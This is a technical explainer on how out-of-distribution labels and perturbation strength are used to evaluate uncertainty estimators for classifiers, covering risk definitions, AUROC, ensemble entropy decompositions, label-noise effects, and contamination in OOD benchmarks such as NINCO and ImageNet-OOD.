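# Out-of-distribution labels and perturbation strength as reference signals for evaluating uncertainty estimators

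## What does it mean to check an uncertainty estimate?

An uncertainty estimator gives each prediction of a machine-learning model a score, which should be higher for riskier predictions. A clinic that sorts scans with an image classifier could send the high-scoring scans to a radiologist and accept the classifier's answer on the rest. Before anyone relies on the score in this way, someone has to check whether it rises with risk. Researchers do this by comparing it with a reference signal, which is something they can observe and believe correlates with risk.

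The most direct way to check an uncertainty estimate is to compare it with whether the model's answer was wrong. Two other reference signals don't require knowing the correct answer. An out-of-distribution (OOD) label marks whether an input came from the same source as the training data or from a different one. For example, a photograph of a house number is OOD for a network trained on pictures of animals. Perturbation strength is how heavily the experimenter corrupts an input, such as how much they blur an image or what share of the words they move in a text. Both signals come from research on image classification, and researchers now use them on language models too.

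### Why there is no answer key

Reference signals are necessary because ordinary datasets don't record how uncertain a prediction should be. If a photograph has only the label "cat", the dataset doesn't show whether a model should give "dog" a probability of 1% or 40%.

Some datasets do provide probabilities that an uncertainty estimate can be checked against. When many people label the same image, as in the image set CIFAR-10H, their votes give a rough estimate of the class probabilities, which depends on how the annotation was organised. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gets exact probabilities by building artificial worlds, each with a known distribution over hidden factors and a fixed rule that turns those factors into an outcome. The model reads a memo that contains only some of the factors, so the same memo can go with different outcomes. Summing over the missing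 factors gives the probability of each outcome. For one memo about a company's finances, the chance of default within a year is exactly 0.123. But the method works only in worlds the experimenter has defined, so it gives no probability for a real photograph or a real company.

Ordinary data doesn't come with correct uncertainty values, and opinions differ on how much this matters. *Position* (2026), an essay on uncertainty in language models, argues that nobody can observe the uncertainty a model should express, so comparing scores with correctness is a stand-in that never reaches an external standard. *Uncertainty evaluation of segmentation models for Earth observation* (2025) also starts from the lack of correct values, but judges a score by how useful it is for practical tasks, such as finding misclassified pixels or anomalies in an image. This practical approach is easier to defend if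 we specify exactly what the score should track, which a line of recent work does using the statistical notion of risk.

### Risk as the thing to be tracked

Risk, in this sense, is the loss that one should expect from using the model's prediction on a given input. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, and Kotelevskii and Panov (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, both build on the same definition:

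$$R(f,x)=\mathbb{E}_{P(Y\mid X=x)}\big[\ell(Y,f(x))\big]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's prediction for input $x$, and the loss function $\ell$ gives the penalty for that prediction when the true answer is $Y$. The average is over the possible values of $Y$ for this input, weighted by their true probabilities.

Suppose a blurry picture shows a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3, and the model assigns 0.9 to "cat" and 0.1 to "dog". Under zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong top answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is 0.3. Under log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the true answer, the risk is 0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 2.303, or about 0.76.

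Some of that risk is unavoidable. Even a predictor that knew the true probabilities would have an average log loss of 0.61, because the picture is ambiguous. This minimum is called the Bayes risk, and the remaining 0.15 is the excess risk. The Bayes risk can serve as a definition of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness or ambiguity in the outcome. The excess risk can define epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which model is right and which more data or a better model could reduce. These definitions add clarity because, as Kotelevskii and Panov complain, the field has no agreed strict definition of either term. However, both quantities depend on the choice of loss. Under zero-one loss, the same prediction has no excess risk, since "cat" is the best possible guess.

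The definition has two limits. Computing the risk requires the true label probabilities, which are unknown, so in practice one has to estimate the risk or use an indicator of it. The definition also assumes that the input has true label probabilities. Kotelevskii and Panov give the example of a pigeon shown to a classifier whose only classes are cat and dog. The probability of "cat" is then vague, and so is the expected loss.

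### The risk correlation experiment

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, put the various tests of uncertainty scores into one scheme. Take $N$ inputs. For each input $x_i$ compute the uncertainty score $u(x_i)$, and record a risk indicator $r(x_i,y'_i)$, an observable quantity that stands in for risk and that may depend on the model's output $y'_i$. Then compute

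$$\xi=\mathrm{Cor}\Big[\big(u(x_i)\big)_{i=1}^{N},\ \big(r(x_i,y'_i)\big)_{i=1}^{N}\Big]$$

where Cor is a rank correlation, a measure that looks only at the order of the values. An experiment of this form is a risk correlation experiment.

Evaluations use ranks because uncertainty scores are not expected to be proportional to risk. One estimator may produce entropies between 0 and 7, another variances below 0.01, and a score of 2 need not mean twice the risk of a score of 1. A rank correlation stays the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the scores, so it can compare estimators that use different scales. For the same reason, it cannot detect a score on the wrong scale. A classifier whose stated chance of error is ten times too small on every input gets the same result as one whose figures are right. Detecting that error requires a separate test of calibration, the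 agreement between stated confidence and the observed frequency of correct answers.

Ielanskyi and colleagues drew three properties of a good uncertainty estimator from the evaluations in eight classification papers published between 2011 and 2023. First, the estimator should give higher scores to test inputs on which the prediction is riskier. Selective prediction tests this, using whether the answer was wrong as the indicator that scores should correlate with. Second, the estimator should score inputs from a different source than the training data at least as high as ordinary test inputs. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tests this, with the OOD label as the indicator. Third, the estimator should score a perturbed copy of an input at least as high as the original. Perturbation detection tests this, with perturbation strength as the indicator.

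In the same paper, the demands about riskier inputs and perturbed copies apply to both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, while the demand about inputs from another source usually applies only to epistemic uncertainty. This fits the definitions above, because training data from one source may give little evidence about which model is right elsewhere, whereas an input from another source need not be ambiguous in itself. Ielanskyi and colleagues also mention an assumption from active learning (choosing which examples to label next) that training on inputs with high epistemic scores should reduce risk the most. They leave it out of their experiments because it requires true labels and some retraining.

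The paper says that an uncertainty estimate "must possess" these properties, but it takes them from what researchers had been testing and does not derive them from the definition of risk. The properties also differ slightly from the tests. For foreign and perturbed inputs, they require only that the score be "not lower", so an estimator that gave every input the same score would satisfy them. That estimator would do no better than chance in the experiments, which reward only strictly higher scores.

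### AUROC

When the indicator has just two values, the usual rank correlation is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name comes from a way of plotting it, but the number has a simpler meaning: it is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. In OOD detection the positive cases are the OOD inputs. In selective prediction they are the wrong answers. (The main text of Ielanskyi and colleagues has this the other way round, with correct answers scoring higher, but their labels mark incorrect answers as positive.)

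Suppose an estimator gives three OOD inputs uncertainty scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and gives three in-distribution inputs, from the same source as the training data, scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The AUROC is the fraction of the nine pairs of one OOD and one in-distribution input in which the OOD input scores higher. The OOD inputs at 0.9 and 0.6 score higher than all three in-distribution inputs, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than two, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Squaring all six scores would not change it, because their order would stay the same. Scores unrelated to whether an input is OOD would give an AUROC of about 0.5, and scores that ranked every in-distribution input above every OOD input would give 0.

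In selective prediction, even a perfect estimator can have an AUROC well below 1. Suppose half the predictions in a test set have a 30% chance of being wrong, the other half have a 10% chance, and an estimator reports exactly those chances. No score based on the input could be more accurate, but the estimator's AUROC is only about 0.66, because most of the 30% predictions turn out right and some of the 10% predictions turn out wrong. Whether a single prediction is wrong is a noisy measure of its risk. AUROC values are therefore more useful for comparing estimators on the same test than for measuring how far any of them is from the truth.

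### What ensembles and Bayesian networks compute

Many of the scores in these experiments come from models that make several predictions for one input. A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, usually an approximate one, and the user draws several sets of weights from it. Both methods produce several probability vectors for each input, and the final prediction is their average.

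The spread of a probability vector $p$ over $K$ classes is its entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$. It is 0 when all the probability lies on one class and $\ln K$ when every class is equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For $M$ members with predictions $p_1,\dots,p_M$ and average $\bar p$, the entropy of the average splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)+I$$

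The sum is the average entropy of the individual members, which researchers commonly take as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. The term $I$, the mutual information, measures how much the members disagree, and it serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Three cases with two members and two classes show how the parts come apart:

| Member predictions | Entropy of the average | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
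|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

(Before rounding, the top row is 0.693 = 0.325 + 0.368.) The averaged prediction and its entropy, usually called predictive entropy, are the same whether the members make confident but opposite predictions or all give both outcomes equal probability. Only the mutual information distinguishes the two cases. A single network produces one vector per input, so it has an entropy but no disagreement to measure.

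Kotelevskii and Panov derive these quantities from the definition of risk under log loss by replacing the unknown true probabilities with the model's own predictions. If each member's prediction is used in turn as the truth and the average as the model's prediction, the excess risk becomes the mutual information. *Excess risk analysis for epistemic uncertainty with application to variational inference* (2022) derives a similar identity in a different way. Other substitutions are equally possible. Using the average as the truth and the members as the model's predictions gives the pair in the top row of the table 0.51 nats instead of 0.37, and using the members for both gives 0.88. All three formulas give zero when the members agree, but they can rank other inputs differently. The value of an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty therefore depends on the choice of substitution as well as the loss.

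More seriously, the substitution assumes that the truth lies somewhere among the members. In the bottom row both members assign 0.9 to the same class. If the true probabilities were (0.1, 0.9), the excess risk would be 1.76 nats, but the mutual information would still be zero. Lahlou and colleagues raise this objection to using disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Disagreement captures the part of the excess risk that comes from limited training data but misses the part that comes from misspecification, where the model family cannot represent the true relationship. They illustrate this by fitting a Gaussian process, a standard method for fitting curves with error bands, to points on either side of a gap. Inside the gap the band fails to contain the true curve. After five more points the band shrinks to almost nothing everywhere, even though the gap is still not properly explored.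 They propose training a second model to predict the first one's errors directly, then subtracting an estimate of the aleatoric part.

The entropies and the mutual information are computed from the predictions alone, so they cannot reveal an error that all the ensemble members share. This is the strongest reason to evaluate uncertainty estimates against a signal from outside the model.

### When the indicator itself is wrong

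An outside signal is useful only to the extent that it correlates with risk, and every such signal is sometimes wrong. The harm from these errors depends more on whether they are systematic than on how many there are.

The harmless case is random error. Suppose that each label flips with probability $p$, whatever the input, and that positive and negative cases are equally common. Of the pairs that the experimenter now compares, a share $(1-p)^2$ consists of two correctly labelled cases, which the estimator orders correctly as often as before. In a share $p^2$ both labels are wrong, so the comparison runs backwards. In the remaining pairs both inputs really belong to the same class, and the "positive" one comes out ahead half the time. Adding these up gives the formula of Ielanskyi and colleagues:

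$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}}=\mathrm{AUROC}\,(1-2p)+p$$

With 10% of labels flipped, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74, while an AUROC of 0.5 stays at 0.5. As long as the flip rate $p$ is below one half, the measured AUROCs rank the estimators in the same order as the true ones. But the differences between them shrink, so a small lead is harder to tell from chance.

Balanced classes are not essential to this. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) gives a more general result, which for the AUROC amounts to

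$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}}=(\pi-\pi')\,\mathrm{AUROC}+\frac{1-\pi+\pi'}{2}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of truly positive cases among those labelled positive, and $\pi'$ their share among those labelled negative. The order still survives whenever $\pi$ exceeds $\pi'$, but the loss can be much larger. If only one answer in ten is really wrong and 10% of the labels flip, half of the answers marked "wrong" are in fact right, and the true 0.80 drops to about 0.65.

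Label errors that depend on the input, however, can make the worse estimator score higher if it shares a bias with the labels. Let A be the estimator that scored the six inputs in the AUROC example. A second estimator, B, gives the OOD inputs 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 and the in-distribution inputs 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4. It orders 7 of the 9 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.78, compared with 0.89 for A. Now suppose that whoever sorted the images went partly by brightness, and put the second in-distribution image among the OOD ones because it was unusually dark. B also gives dark images higher scores, so it gave that image 0.6, where A gave it 0.2. On the faulty labels, A orders 6 of 8 pairs correctly and B orders 7 of 8, so A's AUROC falls to 0.75 and B's rises to 0.88.

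In the analysis by Ielanskyi and colleagues, such reversals depend on the proportion of distorted labels and on how differently an estimator ranks the inputs with distorted labels and the rest. Work on learning from noisy labels reaches similar conclusions. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) proves that moderate noise doesn't change which of two scoring functions is preferred if the noise is independent of the input's features, and warns that noise which varies freely from query to query can make the wrong function look better. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) finds that a learner can still approach the right ranking when the flipped labels are concentrated near the boundary between the classes. However, this result is about training a ranker, and it offers much less reassurance about comparing two finished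 estimators that are both imperfect.

In practice, even random errors can favour one method, as patterned errors do, because the formula describes the average over many possible sets of flips and an experiment uses only one. This chance effect is larger in small test sets. Ielanskyi and colleagues propose labelling the same outputs several times and averaging the resulting correlations. They developed this precaution for generated text, where even deciding whether an answer is correct is error-prone.

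The experimenter usually knows the exact OOD label or perturbation strength, so clerical errors like the dark photograph should be rare. But an accurate label can still be misleading about the risk of error. An undamaged, ordinary image that the model misclassifies counts as a negative case, so an estimator is penalized for rightly giving it a high uncertainty score. *Uncertainty evaluation of segmentation models for Earth observation* makes an explicit exception for this in its noise-detection test. When it computes precision, the share of flagged pixels that are corrupted, it leaves out clean pixels that the model misclassified and scored as highly uncertain.

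## How does an out-of-distribution label serve as a reference signal?

OOD labels are easy to produce. The experimenter trains a classifier on one dataset, adds inputs from a different source to that dataset's test set, and labels the original test inputs 0 and the added inputs 1. The estimator scores every input without access to these labels, and the experimenter computes the AUROC of the scores against the labels.

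Because an out-of-distribution label records only where an input came from, the experimenter can add tens of thousands of images without paying anyone to annotate them. But the test uses only the ranks of the uncertainty scores, so it doesn't measure calibration.

### Where the test comes from

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, set the pattern for this test. Their score was the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability a classifier assigns to its top answer. They treated a low value as a sign that the input was unfamiliar. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with reusing existing datasets for it, at a time when related work often relied on low-quality or proprietary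 data. They trained one of their classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and got these results:

| Added images | AUROC | Average top probability on the added images |
|---|---|---|
| Omniglot (other handwritten characters) | 0.96 | 86% |
| notMNIST (characters in printed typefaces) | 0.85 | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs in black and white | 0.95 | 87% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.90 | 91% |
| Uniform noise | 0.99 | 83% |

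On notMNIST, the classifier assigned printed characters to a particular digit with an average probability of 92%. The AUROC is still 0.85 because real digits usually got an even higher probability. The order of the rows is hard to guess from how the images look. Gaussian noise looks nothing like a digit, yet it was harder to detect than Omniglot's handwriting.

Hendrycks and Gimpel appear to have left out the test images that the classifier got wrong. They describe their selection of test images in two ways, and the proportions in their results fit the description in which they kept only correctly classified images. When they mixed in images of Gaussian noise, test images made up 49% of the mixture for CIFAR-10, where the classifier's error rate was 5%, but only 43% for CIFAR-100, where it was 21%. Leaving out the errors makes the test easier, because a good estimator gives many misclassified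 images high uncertainty scores.

Other pairs of datasets became standard later. Researchers often pair CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) lists SVHN among the OOD sets of OpenOOD, a widely used collection of benchmarks. For ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, researchers have assembled about a dozen OOD sets, including pictures of plants, textures and landscapes.

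### Semantic and covariate shift

Two sources can differ in ways that have very different consequences for a classifier. Under covariate shift the inputs change but their correct labels stay valid, as when a photograph of a dog is blurred or replaced by a drawing. Under semantic shift the new inputs belong to none of the known classes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, write the two as

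$$\text{covariate: } P_{\text{tr}}(x)\neq P_{\text{te}}(x),\quad P_{\text{tr}}(y\mid x)=P_{\text{te}}(y\mid x)$$

$$\text{semantic: } Y_{\text{tr}}\cap Y_{\text{te}}=\varnothing$$

where "tr" and "te" stand for the training and test distributions and $Y$ is the set of labels that occur in each.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's early experiments used OOD inputs both with and without a semantic shift. In one experiment, they trained a classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews and used product reviews as OOD inputs, although product reviews can also be positive or negative. The AUROC was 0.95. In another, they trained on 15 newsgroup subjects and used five other subjects as OOD inputs, which is a semantic shift, and the AUROC was 0.75. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but "OOD" clearly meant different things in the two experiments.

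Researchers still disagree about which shift the label should mark. In the property that Ielanskyi and colleagues formulated, the label marks whether a different process generated the input, so a blurry image of a dog from another source would get the label 1. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, say that a model should still recognise a blurry dog as a dog. Their "full-spectrum" test adds corrupted and redrawn images of known classes to the in-distribution side, with the label 0. Assigning higher uncertainty to blurry images would therefore improve an estimator's score under the first convention and lower it under the second.

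The boundary between the two shifts can also depend on what the classifier has learned. Yang and colleagues imagine a classifier with only the classes "dog" and "vehicle". A cat belongs to a new class, so it is a semantic shift. But if the classifier has learned to separate animals from vehicles, a cat is just an unusual animal.

### Near and far

Benchmarks also sort OOD sets by how close they are to the training data. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of that benchmark, called sets with only a semantic shift near-OOD and sets that also have an obvious covariate shift far-OOD. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 is near-OOD because both sets contain small photographs of objects, taken from the same larger collection of images, while SVHN is far-OOD.

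The choice of OOD set strongly affects the result. Using a standard ImageNet-1K classifier, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.76 on near-OOD sets and 0.85 on far-OOD sets for the maximum softmax probability, an older baseline. ASH, a newer detector, scored 0.78 and 0.96. Reporting only the far-OOD results would therefore make ASH look almost perfect, and its lead over the baseline would look about five times as large as it is on near-OOD sets.

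However, near-OOD sets are not always harder than far-OOD sets. With a CIFAR-100 classifier, the maximum softmax probability did slightly better on the near sets (0.80) than on the far sets (0.78). For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues couldn't define nearness by meaning because the 1,000 classes cover so much. They instead grouped the sets by how well detectors performed on them, so near-OOD detection is harder on ImageNet by construction.

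### No agreed definition

Researchers haven't agreed on a definition of "out-of-distribution" (OOD), which makes all of these choices harder to judge. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, note that no universal mathematical definition exists. They treat an input as OOD if it is unlikely under the training distribution or lies outside its support (the set of inputs it can produce), but they explicitly don't claim that this is a meaningful definition. *Explanation Shift* (2023) calls new data OOD if its distribution differs at all from that of the training inputs. Mukhoti (2023), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection*, starts from the same criterion, then separates the cases in which the labels stay valid.

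These definitions can classify the same input differently, even when inputs are single numbers. Suppose the training inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a second source produces numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The number 0.05 from the second source is OOD by source but not by density, because the training density is near its peak there. About one in 16,000 draws from the training source falls above 4 or below −4, where the density is low even though the source is the right one. None of these numbers lies outside the support, since a normal distribution can produce any value. An estimator that gave higher scores to numbers with lower training density would have an AUROC of about 0.06 for detecting the second source, far below chance.

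The definition of OOD as any difference between distributions is especially broad. If the training data has as many cats as dogs, a test set with 60% cats counts as OOD, even though none of its pictures is unusual. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise this definition and warn that people may mistake progress in limited cases for progress on OOD data in general. They distinguish four types of OOD data (transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions) and ask researchers to state which kind of shift their work covers.

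Zhang and colleagues found no formal definition in earlier work and proposed a much stricter one. A distribution counts as OOD if, for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, there is a region $D$ of inputs and labels with

$$P_{\text{OOD}}(D)>\delta\quad\text{and}\quad P_{\text{ID}}(D)<\varepsilon\ \text{ for all }\varepsilon>0$$

where ID stands for in-distribution. A probability smaller than every positive number is zero, so the definition requires that the two distributions have essentially no overlap. If the training source could have produced even 1% of the new data, the new source doesn't qualify. The definition also fits poorly with the full-spectrum test in the same paper. If the training data contains no heavily blurred dogs, then a distribution of heavily blurred dogs is OOD by this standard, although the test counts them as in-distribution.

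In practice, whoever assembles the dataset decides what counts as OOD. An AUROC for CIFAR-10 and SVHN measures how well a score separates those two datasets, and testing whether the result carries over requires more datasets. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, point out that nobody can draw a random sample of all the concepts a classifier might meet, and they recommend publishing results for each OOD class. When they set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet test images, the detector with the best average still accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which it often classified as sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which it classified as bagels.

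### "Not lower" and the AUROC

Even with a well-chosen OOD set, the test is stricter than the property it is based on, which is only that scores are "not lower" for inputs from another source. For example, a classifier that reads scans might have a 5% chance of error on every scan, whether it comes from the hospital that supplied the training data or from a second hospital. An estimator that reports 5% for every scan has the property and is exactly right about the risk, but its AUROC is 0.5. If it instead reported 6% for scans from the second hospital, it would slightly overstate their risk, but its AUROC would be 1, the same as if it reported 60% for them.

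A high AUROC doesn't guarantee the property either. With no ties, an AUROC of 0.95 means the OOD input scores lower than the test input in one pair out of twenty, which violates the property if it applies to every pair. Counting only these reversed pairs would test the property directly, but an estimator that gives every input the same score would then get a perfect result.

Researchers who use the AUROC assume that inputs from the other source are riskier than test inputs. This assumption may not hold if the other source is a second hospital. It is much safer when the added images show none of the classifier's classes, because then every answer is wrong, but the experimenter still has to check that the images show none of them.

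### OOD sets that contain familiar objects

Many of the sets in use with ImageNet-1K fail this condition. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the common ones and counted those that showed an object from an ImageNet-1K class, leaving out unclear cases:

| OOD set | Images that show an ImageNet-1K object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
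| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of this contamination is categorical, meaning that a whole class in the OOD set falls under an ImageNet-1K class. For example, Places has a class "hayfield", and ImageNet-1K has "hay". Other contamination is incidental. Textures has a category "striped", and the stripes often belong to a zebra, which is an ImageNet-1K class.

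If the contaminated images score like ordinary test images, the formula for label errors in the previous section reduces to

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}}=(1-c)\,\mathrm{AUROC}+\frac{c}{2}$$

where $c$ is the contaminated share. On Places, even a perfect estimator would then get only about 0.70. If that were all, the ranking of estimators would survive, but the errors are not random. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a picture of a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet-1K animal, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer, the stronger of two networks they compared, confidently recognised the oranges, which are an ImageNet-1K class, and this counted as a failure to detect an OOD image. The weaker network guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and got credit for a detection.

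Cleaning the sets also changed how detectors compared. Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the false positive rate, the share of OOD images that a detector accepts at the 95% threshold described above. Removing the contaminated images from Species improved this rate by 25.6% for the maximum softmax probability and by 33.2% for the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes. Contamination had therefore obscured part of the difference between the two methods.

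The opposite mistake is to label data as OOD when the classifier saw that kind of data in training. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes an example. Balachandran wanted a hard test for a document classifier and used memos as the OOD class, but memos were in both the classifier's training data and the detector's reference data. The detector's AUROC was 0.326. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the classifier, the same detector scored 0.911. The low AUROC was entirely due to the wrong label, since the detector had correctly scored memos as in-distribution.

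Balachandran proposes a check for whether a supposedly OOD class leaked into the reference data, without retraining the classifier. The check fits a simple linear classifier using the OOD labels. If this separates the suspect class almost perfectly while every detector without the labels does badly, the class probably leaked. The check caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean settings. Among 24 standard pairs of datasets, it flagged only CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10, which Balachandran attributes to the difficulty of the pair rather than a leak. This is reassuring about the standard pairs, but the evidence comes from one preprint and concerns only this mistake.

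### Shortcuts

An OOD set with no familiar objects can still be too easy to recognise. Its images may differ from the in-distribution images in resolution, file format or photographic style, and an estimator that reacts to these features will separate the two sets without being sensitive to new classes. Zhang and colleagues exclude two older sets, LSUN-R and TIN-R, from OpenOOD because visible artefacts make detection trivial.

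Yang and colleagues compared how strongly detectors respond to photographs of new classes and to ImageNet-R, a set of known classes in changed styles. To make the comparison fair, they used a separate network to match groups of images that were equally far from ImageNet-1K. Several modern detectors, including ViM and ReAct, responded more strongly to the change of style than to the new classes. When the researchers zoomed in on a picture of an ostrich, the classifier's answer stayed the same, but the picture's rank among OOD images, as scored by ViM and ReAct, moved almost 40% toward "OOD".

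They then ran the detectors on untrained networks with random weights. These networks have learned no classes, so a detector that tracks unfamiliar classes should detect nothing. The detectors still responded strongly to covariate shift. A high AUROC on a set with its own visual style may therefore depend little on what the classifier learned.

### Repairs and current benchmarks

Reducing one of these two problems can make the other worse. Taking OOD images from the same collection as the training data avoids differences in style and format. But Bitterwolf and colleagues found contamination of between 20% and 53% in every set they checked from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K. Images from other collections can be less contaminated, but they introduce a covariate shift.

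Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, mostly from outside ImageNet. They looked at every image and removed any in which a known object was even partly visible. They also supply simple artificial images, such as plain black or white ones. These have the sizes and file formats of real ImageNet images, so detectors can't identify them by format. Several detectors that did well on natural photographs failed on these artificial images.

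Yang and colleagues gave priority to a common source and built ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet-21K, with 31,807 images in 637 classes. They removed every class above or below an ImageNet-1K class in the WordNet hierarchy of concepts, then all living things, because their categories overlap in irregular ways. They spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the known ones, which ruled out pairs like viola and violin. Their final review of the images took six hours, less than a second per image, so incidental objects in the background are more likely to remain than in NINCO. An estimator that does well on both sets is less likely to owe its result to either set's weakness.

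OpenOOD v1.5 makes some of these fixes. For the CIFAR tests, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 overlapping images from one OOD set and 1,305 from another. They also tuned detectors on OOD classes that don't occur in the test, whereas earlier researchers had tuned on the test images. But the near-OOD result for ImageNet is an average over NINCO and SSB-hard. If the contamination rate of 41.6% also holds for OpenOOD's version of SSB-hard, and detectors score contaminated images like in-distribution test images, a perfect estimator would get about 0.79 on SSB-hard and 0.90 averaged over the two sets.

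Since then, some papers have screened their OOD sets for known objects more carefully than others. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a benchmark for networks that locate objects in images, removes overlapping categories automatically and adds manual checks. It also sorts its OOD sets into near, far and "farther". *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, but also ImageNet-O, where Bitterwolf and colleagues had found known objects in a fifth of the images.

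## How does perturbation strength serve as a reference signal?

Sorting OOD sets into near and far gives only a rough idea of how much each one differs from the training data. In *Contextualised Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pattern Identification*, Xu-Darme et al. (2023) point out that these labels don't establish which of two OOD sets is further from the training data. They suggest perturbing ordinary test images instead, because the experimenter can then control the size of the difference, for example by setting the angle of a rotation or the width of a blur.

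Perturbing existing images avoids the need for new ones. The correct label usually stays valid, so the perturbation is a controlled covariate shift. A good estimator's uncertainty score should rise with the strength of the perturbation, but several measures of that rise exist, and they can disagree sharply about the same scores.

### Comparing copies of the same input

Ielanskyi and colleagues define a corruption function $p(x,s)$, which takes an input $x$ and a strength $s$ and returns a damaged copy. The estimator scores copies of one input at several strengths, and the experimenter computes the rank correlation between those scores and the strengths. Averaging over all $N$ inputs gives

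$$\xi_{\text{perturb}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{Cor}\big[\,u(p(x_i,s)),\ s\,\big]$$

Monotonicity is how consistently the uncertainty score rises as perturbation strength increases. When it is measured with a coefficient that runs from −1 to 1, the result is 1 only if the score rises at every step for every input, and close to 0 if the scores are unrelated to the strength.

Comparing copies of the same input removes the effect of differences in difficulty between inputs. Suppose ten clean images have uncertainty scores of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and blurring raises each score by 0.01. The correlation between blur strength and uncertainty score is then 1 within every image. But the AUROC for telling the blurred images from the clean ones is only 0.55, because a blurred easy image still scores lower than most of the clean images.

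The comparison within inputs also requires only the weaker assumption that more damage makes the same image riskier. The pooled AUROC treats every blurred image as riskier than every clean one, even if the blurred one shows an obvious fire engine and the clean one a rare bird half hidden by leaves. However, a rank correlation within one image ignores the size of the change in estimated uncertainty, so a rise of 0.01 counts as much as a rise of 1.

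The October 2025 version of the paper, which Ielanskyi and colleagues later published at ICLR, doesn't specify the coefficient in this formula or the number of strengths. Its description of how methods compete mentions only "AUC", which requires either two strengths or a division of the strengths into two groups. With two strengths, the AUROC for one input is 1 if the more damaged copy scores higher, 0 if lower and 0.5 if they tie. The average is then the share of inputs whose score rises, with ties counting half. Scores unrelated to strength would get 0.5 on that scale rather than 0, so a reader needs to know the coefficient to interpret the number.

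### Averaging the scores first

Xu-Darme and colleagues do the two steps in the opposite order. They average the scores over the whole test set at each strength, then compute a single correlation between these averages and the strengths. They use Spearman's coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation applied to ranks.

An example with three inputs and five rising strengths shows how much the order matters. The last column gives Spearman's coefficient for each row:

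| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Correlation with strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.9 |
| Input B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −1.0 |
| Input C | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.30 | 1.60 | 1.0 |
| Average score | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 1.0 |

Computing the correlation within each input and then averaging gives (0.9 − 1 + 1)/3, or 0.3. Averaging the scores across inputs first gives a correlation of 1.0. B's uncertainty score falls with every increase in perturbation strength, but the averaged scores don't show this because C's score rises by 1.4 while B's falls by only 0.4.

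The better choice depends on how people will use the score. This estimator would work well for a hospital that averages the scores over a day's scans to notice when its scanner is deteriorating. But cases like B would mislead a hospital that uses each scan's score to decide whether to send that scan to a radiologist.

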